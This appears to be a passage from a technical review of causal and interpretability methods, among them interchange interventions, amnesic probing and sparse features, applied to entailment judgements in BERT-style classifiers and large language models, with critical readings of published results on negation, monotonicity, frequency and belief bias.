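Its output is simply *h*<sub>2</sub>. A probe reads *i* + *j* from *h*<sub>1</sub> perfectly, but swapping *h*<sub>1</sub> never changes the output.

The researchers applied the method to MQNLI, a dataset of generated sentences with several quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "Every baker eats no bread" contradicts "No angry baker eats no bread". A natural logic algorithm labels each pair by working up a tree, comparing matching words first, then the phrases they form, and finally the whole sentences. On the hardest train-test split, BERT scored 88.5%. A bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, scored 46.3% even though it labelled 99.4% of the training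 data correctly.

The tree has 14 intermediate results, such as the relation between the two object phrases. For each one, Geiger and colleagues ran swaps among 1,000 examples that the model had labelled correctly. For almost every result, they found a sizeable group of examples on which BERT matched the algorithm, but the groups for the LSTM were much smaller. The best match for the relation between the object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise's object. Probes detected this relation at nearly all the places tested, but swaps had the right effect at only a few.

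Each test concerned one intermediate result, and the groups of agreeing examples may differ from one result to the next, so these results do not show that BERT follows the whole tree at once. BERT's training data also included pairs of matching phrases labelled with their relation, which helped it learn the intermediate steps. Without these examples, its accuracy was only 54.5%. The experiment therefore shows that BERT can learn such steps from labelled phrases, but gives little evidence about whether ordinary NLI training would produce them.

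A model can also give the right answers without the expected internal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes BERT models that labelled MQNLI very accurately after training with added examples, but swaps at the location assigned to one phrase relation seldom had the effect that the algorithm requires. When the researchers made agreement on swaps part of the training objective, BERT became nearly perfect at both labelling and agreement on swaps if the location was in the sixth layer or later. A model with low agreement at the prescribed location may still represent the relation elsewhere.

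### Learning where to intervene

Swapping a whole vector exchanges everything in it, including information unrelated to the hypothesis. Swapping individual numbers within the vector is more selective, but a concept may be spread over many of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a tiny network that decides whether two statements are both true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

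*h*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> cos 20° − *x*<sub>2</sub> sin 20°

*h*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> sin 20° + *x*<sub>2</sub> cos 20°

and answers "true" if *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> is greater than 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

When the first statement is false and the second is true, the hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94. When both are true, they are 0.60 and 1.28. If *h*<sub>1</sub> alone represented the first statement, copying it from the second case into the first should change the output to "true". But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network still outputs "false". The network does represent the first statement separately, since rotating the hidden values back by 20° recovers *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>. Copying the first rotated value and then reversing the rotation gives a sum of 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

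Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation from data. Let *h*<sub>b</sub> be the vector for the original input, *h*<sub>s</sub> the vector for the input that supplies the new value, *R* the rotation, and *D* a matrix that selects some of the rotated dimensions. The altered vector is

*h*′ = *R*<sup>−1</sup>[*D R h*<sub>s</sub> + (*I* − *D*) *R h*<sub>b</sub>],

where *I* is the identity matrix. The network's own parameters stay fixed. Training adjusts only *R*, so that the network's answers after a swap match the algorithm's. The share of swaps on which they match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

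On the MoNLI task, the method found a rotation with 100% interchange accuracy for a model whose labels were all correct, which appears much stronger than agreement on 98 examples. Geiger and colleagues then found that they could divide the swapped dimensions into two parts, one for each noun, so the dimensions thought to represent "narrower" or "broader" actually recorded the two words.

A representation that stores the two words passes the test because swapping both nouns also swaps the relation between them. If "pugs" and "dogs" replace "trees" and "elms", later layers can compute the new relation from the words. In terms of the causal diagram for NLI-XY, the researchers were looking for the word-pair relation but had found a copy of the word pair. A second task gave a clearer result. The task was to determine whether two pairs of objects were alike, meaning that both pairs contained identical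 objects or both contained different ones. The researchers could not split the representation of "same" into representations of the individual objects.

### Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

A rotation is only one kind of map between a network's vectors and an algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, then, under certain assumptions, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different vectors in each layer, that for every possible output each layer has some vector that leads to it, and that the network is large enough for the algorithm.

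Roughly, the proof works because an unrestricted map can act as a lookup table if each vector uniquely identifies its input. For each combination of swapped parts, the map sends the network to a state that produces the answer the algorithm requires. Perfect interchange accuracy would then not show how the network normally computes its answer.

Sutter and colleagues also learned some of these maps in practice, using Pythia language models and a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. For example, the right completion of "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% even for models with random parameters, which cannot do the task at all, so the map itself must have learned the solution. With a rotation, which is a linear map, interchange accuracy for the largest model they tested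 rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and came close to 100% only after full training.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem. They grant that a network implements an algorithm even if the map is strange, because the map lets researchers control the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. A good explanation must also predict what happens with new inputs, which a map unrelated to how the network works is unlikely to do. They cite 2025 research in which linear alignments helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task.

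In the equality experiments, non-linear maps reached close to perfect interchange accuracy for two of the three algorithms. For the third, which copies the first object before doing anything else, accuracy never rose much above 50%. Geiger and colleagues also suggest that the maps guaranteed by the theorem are hard to learn in practice, but that describes only the third algorithm.

The argument about new inputs has better support. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, interchange accuracy was low. They too conclude that generalisation should be central to this kind of analysis, so the two sides disagree more about what "implement" means than about practice. For NLI, researchers could learn the map with one set of nouns and contexts and test it on another, much as the MoNLI study did with fine-tuning. They could also repeat the search on a randomly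 initialised model to see how much the map achieves by itself. The 100% result on MoNLI came from a rotation, so the objection applies less to it, but even linear maps sometimes achieved higher interchange accuracy than the network's accuracy on the task.

### Removing a feature

Instead of exchanging a feature, researchers can try to delete it. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses a linear probe to decide what to delete. A linear probe reads a feature along certain directions in the space of possible vectors. If *r* is such a direction, with length 1, then

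*x* − (*x* · *r*)*r*

is the vector *x* without its component along *r*. For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

One removal is seldom enough, because a new probe may find the same feature along other directions. The procedure therefore alternates between training a probe and removing its directions until a probe does no better than always choosing the most common value. If *X* contains the vectors for all examples and *R*<sub>0</sub>, …, *R*<sub>*n*</sub> are the projections onto the directions found at each step, the result is

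*PX* = (*I* − (*R*<sub>0</sub> + … + *R*<sub>*n*</sub>))*X*.

The model's classifier then receives *PX* in place of *X*. Under the original reasoning, the model relied on the feature if accuracy drops more than it does when random directions are removed, and did not use the feature if accuracy does not drop.

In their study of interventional probing, Rozanova and colleagues tested this reasoning on NLI-XY, where the answer should be known in advance. A model that gets about 80% of the pairs right should become less accurate if it loses information about both monotonicity and the word-pair relation. They removed each feature separately, then both together, and finally the gold label. The table shows the change in NLI-XY accuracy, in percentage points.

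| Removed from the classifier's input | RoBERTa + HELP (79.8% before) | RoBERTa, two-stage fine-tuning (about 80% before) | RoBERTa without HELP (about 57% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pair relation | +0.06 | +0.11 | +8.99 |
| Monotonicity | −0.09 | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| Both features | +0.32 | −1.67 | −2.27 |
| Gold label | −1.57 | −16.53 | +0.10 |

Removing both features slightly increased the HELP-trained model's accuracy. The removal had worked by the procedure's own standard, since the accuracy of a probe for the six combinations of features fell from 64.5% to 20.5%. Even removing the gold label lowered the model's accuracy by only 1.57 points. By the original reasoning, these results would mean that the model's choice of label doesn't depend on the two features that determine the correct label, or on any representation of the correct label.

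That conclusion is not believable, because the high context TCE of the same kind of model shows that its answers depend heavily on monotonicity or on words closely tied to it. The two-stage model is an exception. Removing the gold label lowered its accuracy to 63.7%, only about four points above the accuracy of always answering "non-entailment" on the test portion.

### Why removal had so little effect

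Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the procedure removed too little. Monotonicity has two values and the word-pair relation has three, so each probe supplies only a few directions to remove, while RoBERTa's vector has 1,024 dimensions. If the vector holds the same information in several forms, the classifier can still use what remains. Removing a similarly small number of random directions, as a control, also consistently left accuracy unchanged, so comparing the two removals does not show whether the classifier does not use the feature or the procedure failed to remove it.

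After the procedure meant to remove linear information about the gold label, the classifier still answered 78% of the pairs correctly. Either the procedure left some of that information behind, or the classifier was using information encoded in non-linear ways. Rozanova and colleagues argue that they can ignore non-linear information because the model's final classification layer is linear and could not use it. But a linear classifier with 78% accuracy is close to a successful linear probe for the gold label, which would mean that the procedure had left linear information behind. The other explanation is also realistic, since RoBERTa's standard classifier has a non-linear step before its last layer.

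Using accuracy as the outcome adds another uncertainty, because newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out. The change-of-prediction rate would count both, but the study gives only accuracies. Removing the word-pair relation raised the accuracy of RoBERTa without HELP by nearly 9 points, so at least that percentage of its answers must have changed. The study's BERT models gained even more, up to 13.7 points, but the doubts about their output labels make those results hard to interpret.

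### Keeping only the feature

Rozanova and colleagues therefore reversed the procedure. Mnestic probing, from the Greek word for memory, keeps the directions that the probes found and deletes everything else:

(*I* − *P*)*X* = (*R*<sub>0</sub> + … + *R*<sub>*n*</sub>)*X*.

In the example above, keeping the direction (1, 0) turns (3, 4) into (3, 0). The researchers started with the first probe's directions, added those of each later probe in turn, and measured NLI-XY accuracy at every step.

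Accuracy rose sharply with the first few directions for the gold label and for the combination of both features, and nearly as fast with the directions for the word-pair relation. It also rose with the directions for monotonicity, but not dramatically faster than with random directions. The study does not conclude from this that monotonicity is critical to the classifier.

As few as three random directions sometimes matched the accuracy of the full vector, but other random choices scored much lower. A single random control can therefore be misleadingly high or low, so researchers need many draws to see the range. In this experiment, the probes' directions stood out mainly because they raised accuracy steadily, while random ones made it fluctuate.

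Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, and keeping only that feature tests whether it is sufficient. When the representation holds several copies of the same information, any one of them may be sufficient and none necessary. The success of the gold label's directions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because in a model that is right about 80% of the time, the directions that separate the correct labels will largely coincide with those that separate the model's own answers, whatever features those answers depend on.

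### Sparse features

More recent research replaces the probe's few directions with a large set of features found by a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite each of a model's vectors as a combination of a few features from that set. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, used this method to study how Pythia-70M, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B represent relations between words. Their prompts were neutral sentences such as "The word A relates to B", with word pairs from WordNet.

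For each relation, the researchers selected the 256 or 296 features, out of 32,768, with the most weight in a linear probe. To measure sufficiency, they added these features to the representation of an unrelated word pair and recorded how much more often the probe then predicted the relation. To measure necessity, they set the features to zero for pairs that had the relation and recorded how often the probe stopped predicting it.

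| Relation | Pythia-70M, added / removed | GPT-2, added / removed | Llama 3.1, added / removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 19% / 14% | 2% / 5% | 66% / 24% |
| Antonymy | 16% / 21% | 3% / 13% | 79% / 62% |
| Hypernymy | 25% / 14% | 9% / 4% | 69% / 35% |
| Hyponymy | 16% / 20% | 4% / 14% | 75% / 41% |

The interventions had large effects only in Llama 3.1. Intervening on the same number of randomly chosen features produced less than a tenth of the effect of intervening on the selected ones. This is a more useful control than the random directions used in amnesic probing.

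Diera and Scherp conclude that hypernymy is encoded redundantly, because adding its features has a strong effect and removing them a weak one, while hyponymy depends on a compact set of features. The percentages for Llama 3.1 only modestly support this. Removal changed the probe's answer for 35% of the hypernymy pairs and 41% of the hyponymy pairs. Removal can only make the probe miss a relation that it had detected before, and in the main probing experiment its best accuracy was 75% for hypernymy and 84% for hyponymy. If those rates also apply here, removal undid about half of the correct answers for each relation. The contrast is clearer in the probe's confidence, measured as its preference for the relation over the nearest alternative. On a standardised scale, removal reduced this preference by 0.18 for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy.

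Connecting these results to NLI would require knowing which relation puts the narrower term first, but the study is inconsistent about this. One of its examples of hypernymy has "dog" followed by "animal", and another has "animal" followed by "dog".

A more basic limit is that the outcome measured is the probe's answer. Diera and Scherp selected features because the probe gives them weight, then showed that changing those features changes the probe's answer. They therefore make no claim about the language model's own output.

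In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) measured the model's output, but on a task of predicting names rather than entailment. GPT-2 small completed sentences like those Sutter and colleagues used. Munigety found 15 sparse features that each responded strongly to one name. Removing one of these features reduced the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7 on the same scale. With all 15 removed at once, the model was still correct on 98% of the prompts. The features affected the model's output, but the model did not need them, much as RoBERTa could do without the directions that amnesic probing removed.

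The features that responded more selectively to a name tended to have less effect on the output (correlation −0.56), so selectivity was a poor guide to which features affected it most. When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features still responded to their names, but removing them had much less effect. Likewise, a probe could still detect a feature that carries monotonicity in one set of contexts after moving to others where it no longer influences the label, so researchers would have to repeat both the probe and the intervention in the new contexts.

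## Semantic features in the entailment judgements of large language models

A classifier fine-tuned for NLI picks from a fixed set of labels and always gives the same label to the same sentence pair. A large language model instead receives the two sentences in a prompt and writes an answer. Researchers can still swap a context or a word pair and see whether the answer changes, but the answer also depends on the wording of the prompt, on chance and on any reasoning the model writes first. The model's training data may also include the test items.

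### Adapting the measures

*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) lists five prompts for the same entailment question. The possible answers are "entailment" or "other" in one prompt and "yes" or "no" in another. Two more add solved examples to these, and the fifth describes the model as an expert linguist. In the causal diagram, the prompt is another surface variable, with an arrow to the prediction but none to the gold label.

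Changing the prompt can change many predictions even when accuracy changes little. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, asked 14 models whether the conclusions of 160 short arguments followed from their premises. Mean accuracy was 82.7% without solved examples and 79.1% with four. Of 6,720 paired answers, 786 were right only without the examples and 546 only with them. Since there were two possible answers, these were all the changed predictions, a change-of-prediction rate of 19.8%. Adding a single example changed 8.9% of the answers and asking for step-by-step thinking changed 11.4%, but neither changed accuracy by more than about half a point. Two-thirds of the runs involved sampling, so some answers would have changed even with the same prompt.

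Sampling therefore needs its own baseline. Let *p* be the probability that a model answers "entailment" to the original pair and *p*′ the probability after an edit. One run on each version will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*). If both probabilities are 0.8, the answers differ 32% of the time, although the edit has no effect. Researchers can run each version twice to find out how often the model disagrees with itself, and subtract the average:

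[*p*(1 − *p*′) + *p*′(1 − *p*)] − ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (*p*′ − *p*)².

This excess disagreement is zero exactly when the edit leaves the probability unchanged. Beckers points out that estimating probabilities from repeated runs is practical when there are few possible answers, as in NLI. A majority vote over several runs also reduces noise, but it misses a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.6.

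The reasoning a model writes before it answers is a mediator between the sentence pair and the answer. To estimate the total effect, researchers should have the model write new reasoning for the altered pair. To estimate the direct effect, they could show it the altered pair with the reasoning it wrote for the original and ask only for the final answer. This comes close to Pearl's natural direct effect, which researchers could not isolate for monotonicity by editing the sentences. This method only works if the provider lets researchers insert reasoning. A model would also rarely write reasoning that doesn't match its input, so its reaction to such text may not be typical.

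The last problem is that models may have memorised the test items, since NLI-XY and the datasets behind it have been public for years. Researchers can create new items by combining new contexts and word pairs and labelling them with the monotonicity rule. Asking a language model to write whole sentence pairs is riskier, because the hypotheses alone can reveal the labels. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B write hypotheses for part of SNLI. BERT classifiers given only these hypotheses predicted the labels with 86–96% accuracy, compared with 67% for a simpler classifier on the crowd workers' hypotheses.

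### The four intervention sets with a prompted model

Under these conditions, an experiment with the four sets could run as follows:

1. Build new before-and-after pairs from contexts and word pairs, with labels from the rule.
2. Choose several prompts in advance, and use the same prompt for both members of a pair.
3. Run each member about 20 times, with fresh reasoning each time, and estimate the probability of "entailment".
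4. Calculate the excess disagreement for each set and prompt, and resample by seed for the margin of error.

The probabilities in this example are invented:

| Set and edit | *p* → *p*′ | Single runs disagree | Excess disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *I*<sub>0</sub>: "I do not have any sugar / brown sugar" becomes "I have some sugar / brown sugar" | 0.90 → 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| *I*<sub>1</sub>: sugar / brown sugar becomes brown sugar / sugar after "I do not have any" | 0.90 → 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
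| *I*<sub>2</sub>: "He has no interest in" becomes "I don't want to argue about this in front of", with seafood / oysters | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| *I*<sub>3</sub>: students / first-year students becomes people / women in "There are no ___ yet" | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Without the correction, the wording change in *I*<sub>2</sub> would seem to have more than half the effect of the meaning change in *I*<sub>0</sub>, but almost all of that 0.44 is sampling noise. The measure also squares the shift, which makes small effects look smaller, so the results should include the probabilities themselves.

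For the two label-changing sets, researchers can also report the increase in the probability of the new gold label, which is 0.75 in the first row. This measure is signed, so a model that is always wrong scores −1 instead of looking like a perfect reasoner. With two labels, its average equals accuracy before the edit plus accuracy after the edit, minus 1. It can therefore be calculated from accuracy on a well-built set, and an effect estimate mainly adds the comparison with label-preserving edits.

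The TCEs and DCEs that Rozanova and colleagues published are for fine-tuned classifiers. None of the studies below ran the four sets on a model from 2025 or 2026. These studies report accuracy or how often answers repeat, on other material, though some of their figures can be converted into change-of-prediction rates.

### Negation

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested recent open and closed models on questions with and without a negation. The models gave the same answer to both versions in 37–71% of cases, for example naming "Madrid" as a city that is not the capital of Spain.

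These rates resemble a TCE but don't translate into one for NLI. In the question about Spain, "not" rules out one city and leaves many correct answers, while in an entailment pair it reverses which of two sentences follows from the other. A repeated answer is also wrong only if the original answer was right, so a model that had named Barcelona as the capital could correctly repeat it when asked which city is not the capital. Some models may have treated the "not" as a mistake, because people seldom ask that kind of question.

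A model can fail this way even if it can process negation internally. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight models have components that handle negation correctly, but that shortcuts in later layers override them.

Some of the difficulty may lie in how a sentence expresses negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tests the same inferences with no negation, with "not" and with a negative prefix, which is close to the design of a label-preserving set. The match is imperfect because the two negated forms of some expressions differ in meaning. An event with a probability of exactly one half is "not likely", but few people would call it "unlikely". The benchmark's review of earlier work cites Elkins and Chun (2026), who found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77%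 of the time under simple negation and 100% of the time under compound negation.

### Monotonicity

The best evidence on monotonicity in these studies is indirect and comes from syllogisms, arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "No fish are mammals; all whales are mammals; therefore no fish are whales." The frame "No fish are ___" is downward monotone, and the second premise states that "whales" is a narrower term than "mammals", so the conclusion follows by the same rule as in NLI-XY. Here, though, the argument states the word-pair relation, which an NLI model has to know already.

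Six of the 14 models that Poddar and colleagues tested scored above 95%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 99.6%. Half of the items used invented words, as in "All blargs are zimons", so familiarity with the words can't explain such scores. Models this accurate must get nearly all the downward steps in the dataset right, which the older fine-tuned models did not do without special training. However, Poddar and colleagues do not report separate scores for upward and downward steps, and syllogisms use only a few operators. Syllogisms also have only 24 valid forms, which a model could have memorized.

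Linguists disagree about other operators, and *Selection Shapes the Boundary* (2026) gives "only" and "many" as examples. "Only Ann ate fruit" seems to entail "Only Ann ate raspberries", but the second sentence also implies that Ann ate raspberries, which the first does not guarantee. "Many raspberries were mouldy" entails "Many fruits were mouldy" if "many" means a large number, but not if it means a large share. A capable model that departs from the gold label on such items may be using the other reading. Researchers would need to know which reading the model had adopted before counting a changed or unchanged answer as a failure.

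### Hypotheses that the model already believes

A large language model has stored many facts, so it may accept a hypothesis because the hypothesis is true, whether or not it follows from the premise. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using three models that are now several generations old. They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. Then they paired the hypothesis with a premise about the same people or things but with a randomly chosen predicate, so that the premise should no longer entail the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not entail "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

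LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when it classified the hypothesis as true, GPT-3.5 was 2.2 times as likely, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises entailed their hypotheses by accident, which inflates the error count. The comparison is also observational, and the hypotheses a model classifies as true may differ from the others in further ways.

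Swapping the names in a pair comes closer to an intervention. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment survives if another place and another food take their place. McKenna and colleagues replaced the original names with ones that are frequent in news text. Recall, the share of true entailments that a model accepts, fell sharply:

| Model | Recall, original names | Recall, new names | Accuracy, before → after | Answers changed, at least |
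|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 68.4% | 53.7% | 67% → 64% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.3% | 55.3% | 68% → 65% | 34% |
| PaLM-540B | 76.2% | 52.4% | 74% → 65% | 15% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the published precision and recall if half of the pairs are entailments, as they are when every pair appears in both directions. GPT-3.5 lost only about three points of accuracy because it also stopped accepting many false entailments. This small drop does not show that at least a third of its answers changed, a DCE of at least 0.34, even though everything relevant to the inference stayed the same.

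Some of the new sentences were strange ("Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith"), which may account for part of the effect. But GPT-3.5's recall was higher with rare names (66.5%) than with frequent ones (55.3%). McKenna and colleagues conclude that models use names to retrieve stored facts, and that they do worse at new inferences about things that appear more often in their training data. Instructing the models to ignore stored facts made little difference.

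To work around this problem, *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) has the model produce factual alternatives to the original pair and uses its answers to these as extra evidence. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) studied the harder case in which a premise contradicts one stored fact but the answer depends on another. For example, to answer what language people around the Eiffel Tower would speak if it stood in Rome, the model has to set aside the tower's real location but still use the fact that Romans speak Italian. Leading models of the time struggled with such questions, and simple fine-tuning did not always help.

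### Common words and general words

McKenna and colleagues also found that models were more likely to accept a hypothesis whose verb phrase was more common than the premise's. Broader terms tend to be more common than narrower ones, so word frequency often predicts the right answer for an upward context. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) followed this up with newer models in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, separating test pairs on which frequency points to the correct label from those on which it points to the wrong one. The scores below are areas under the curve, which summarise how well a model's confidence separates entailments from non-entailments across all cut-offs.

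| Model | Frequency helps | Frequency misleads | Helps, after fine-tuning | Misleads, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 61.7 | 85.2 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 8B | 73.5 | 65.0 | 80.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 | 57.2 | 83.6 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 | 70.6 | 85.3 | 69.7 |

Fine-tuning on inference data widened the gap for every model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that it reinforces the frequency shortcut and weakens inference in the other direction. The table supports the first claim but not the second. Scores on pairs where frequency helps rose by up to 18 points, with large gains for the smaller models. Scores on pairs where frequency misleads changed by less than three points, rising for two models and falling for two.

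The two groups contain different sentence pairs, so the misleading pairs may be harder for other reasons. A label-preserving set could settle this. "Raspberry" is rarer than "fruit", but "dog" is more common than "canine", although the first term is narrower in both pairs. If a model accepts "I ate a raspberry, so I ate a fruit" but is less confident about "I saw a dog, so I saw a canine", frequency is a likely cause. In downward contexts, the correct hypothesis usually contains the rarer word, so a model that relied on frequency would behave much like one that treats every context as upward.

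### Believable and unbelievable conclusions

People often accept a bad argument because they agree with its conclusion. SemEval, a series of shared tasks in language processing, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to the same tendency in language models, known as the content effect. In one training item, the premises are that some canines are not fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that all canines are mammals. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the dataset has 960 syllogisms, balanced across the four combinations of valid or invalid and believable or unbelievable.

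Let *A*<sub>vb</sub> be a system's accuracy in percent on valid, believable items, *A*<sub>vu</sub> its accuracy on valid, unbelievable ones, and *A*<sub>ib</sub> and *A*<sub>iu</sub> the same for invalid items. The content effect is

CE = ¼( |*A*<sub>vb</sub> − *A*<sub>vu</sub>| + |*A*<sub>ib</sub> − *A*<sub>iu</sub>| + |*A*<sub>vb</sub> − *A*<sub>ib</sub>| + |*A*<sub>vu</sub> − *A*<sub>iu</sub>| ).

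CE measures more than its name suggests. A model that answers purely by believability has a CE of 100, as it should. But a model that always answers "invalid" has a CE of 50, because the last two terms compare valid with invalid items and so measure a preference for one answer.

Chance also produces a measured content effect. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, show that if a system has the same true accuracy *a* in all four groups of *N* items, its expected measured effect is about 200√(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)). The English test set had only 191 items, so even a 98% accurate system with no content effect would have a measured effect of about 2.3 on average. They compared the competition's submissions on that test with simulations of such systems, and only four had an effect distinguishable from chance.

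Kartáč and colleagues also tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B, in three roles on 500 training items. The last column shows the results of their formula for four groups of 125.

| Who does what | Accuracy | Content effect | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges the argument | 84.2% | 14.7 | 3.7 |
| The model translates it into logic and judges the formulas | 79.2% | 20.2 | 4.1 |
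| The model translates it and a theorem prover judges the formulas | 95.8% | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The prover uses only the form of the argument, so content can affect the result only through a faulty translation. With the prover, the remaining effect of content is about what chance would produce. Translating the arguments into formulas without using the prover did not help the model, possibly because the formulas still contained meaningful words such as "computer".

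A near-perfect score in the competition does not necessarily mean that a language model did the reasoning. Fu, He and colleagues (2026) achieved a perfect score on the English task by using a language model to help identify the form of each syllogism, which a program then looked up in a table of the 24 valid forms. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, relied on the model itself, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on arguments with placeholders in place of real things, and it reached 96.3%. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2026), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, reduced the influence of plausibility on validity judgements by separating the two concepts inside the model.

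At this level of accuracy, labelling errors matter as much as reasoning errors. Kartáč and colleagues examined their full system's 21 errors on the 500 training items and attributed ten to wrong gold labels, nine to differences between Aristotelian and modern logic, and only two to clear mistakes by the system.

### What 56.2% agreement with believability means

Poddar and colleagues scored each answer twice, against the argument's validity and against the believability of its conclusion. Averaged over the 14 models, the answers agreed with validity 81.7% of the time and with believability 56.2% of the time. The researchers interpret the second figure as a weakness in judging plausibility, but the prompt asked only whether the conclusion followed. Validity and believability coincide on 82 of the 160 items, so a model that judged validity perfectly would agree with believability 51.2% of the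 time. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with believability 51.7% of the time, which is close to the result expected from a model that did what the prompt asked.

The study measures belief bias as accuracy on the 82 items where validity and believability agree minus accuracy on the 78 where they conflict. The average was 10.8 points. The measure also depends on which answer a model prefers. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 agreeing items are invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 conflicting ones, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have a belief bias of 52 points.

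The third column below estimates how much of each model's score comes from this imbalance. It shows the bias that would result if the model accepted valid and invalid arguments at its actual rates, regardless of content. The last column shows how often the model's predictions changed when invented words replaced the real ones, which the study reports as a consistency score.

| Model | Measured bias (points) | Bias expected without any content effect | Answers changed by invented words |
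|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7.9 | 4.2 | 7.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 | 2.4 | 17.1% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 28.0 | 29.8 | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.6 | 23.1 | 19.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.9 | 42.9 | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | −13.7 | −24.6 | 17.5% |

Nearly all of Llama 3.2 3B's belief bias score, by far the largest of any model, is explained by its tendency to call arguments invalid, which it did for 84% of the valid ones. Gemma 3 27B leans towards believable conclusions once its tendency to accept too many arguments of every kind is taken into account, although its uncorrected score suggests the opposite bias. Across all 14 models, about 4 of the 10.8 points of apparent belief bias remain after correcting for such tendencies.

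The Qwen model's result may be partly an artefact. The model accepted almost no invalid arguments but also rejected more than half of the valid ones. Kartáč and colleagues had to rerun Qwen models whose output reached the length limit before giving a usable answer. Scoring such unfinished answers as "invalid" would produce this pattern.

The last column is the closest of these figures to a DCE, since the words change while the form of the argument and the gold label stay fixed. As with the guessing models earlier, interpreting it requires each model's rate of "valid" answers. Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek V3.1 both changed 7.9% of their answers. Llama answered "valid" only about 9% of the time, and random guessing at that rate would have changed just 16% of answers. Random guessing at DeepSeek's rate would have changed 49%, so DeepSeek's stability means far more.

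### Whether the models' explanations match the effects

A large language model can also explain its answer, and researchers can use effect estimates to check the explanation. Suppose a model accepts "The man wears glasses" as entailed, and researchers insert a word to make it "The man wears tinted glasses". If the answer changes to neutral, an explanation that doesn't mention the tint omits the cause of the change. An explanation can easily pass this test by repeating the whole hypothesis, though. If the model samples its answers, the change may also be due to chance, so researchers would have to compare many runs with and without the insertion.

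Comparing whole concepts avoids some of these problems. Researchers estimate each concept's effect on the answer over many pairs and count how often the explanations mention it. If negation shifted the probability of entailment by 0.7 and appeared in 95% of explanations, while well-known names shifted it by 0.3 and never appeared, the explanations would correctly include negation but omit the influence of the names. The name swaps by McKenna and colleagues show that names can have such an influence. The swaps changed at least a third of GPT-3.5's answers, so an explanation from the model that mentioned only the meaning of the verbs would have been incomplete.

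A model can also predict its own behaviour. Beckers describes a test that compares a model's prediction of how it would answer an altered prompt with its actual answer. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) used this approach and concluded, in Beckers' summary, that models still did rather poorly. Their version suits models that always give the same answer to the same prompt. For a model that samples its answers, the test should compare the prediction with the distribution of answers over repeated runs.

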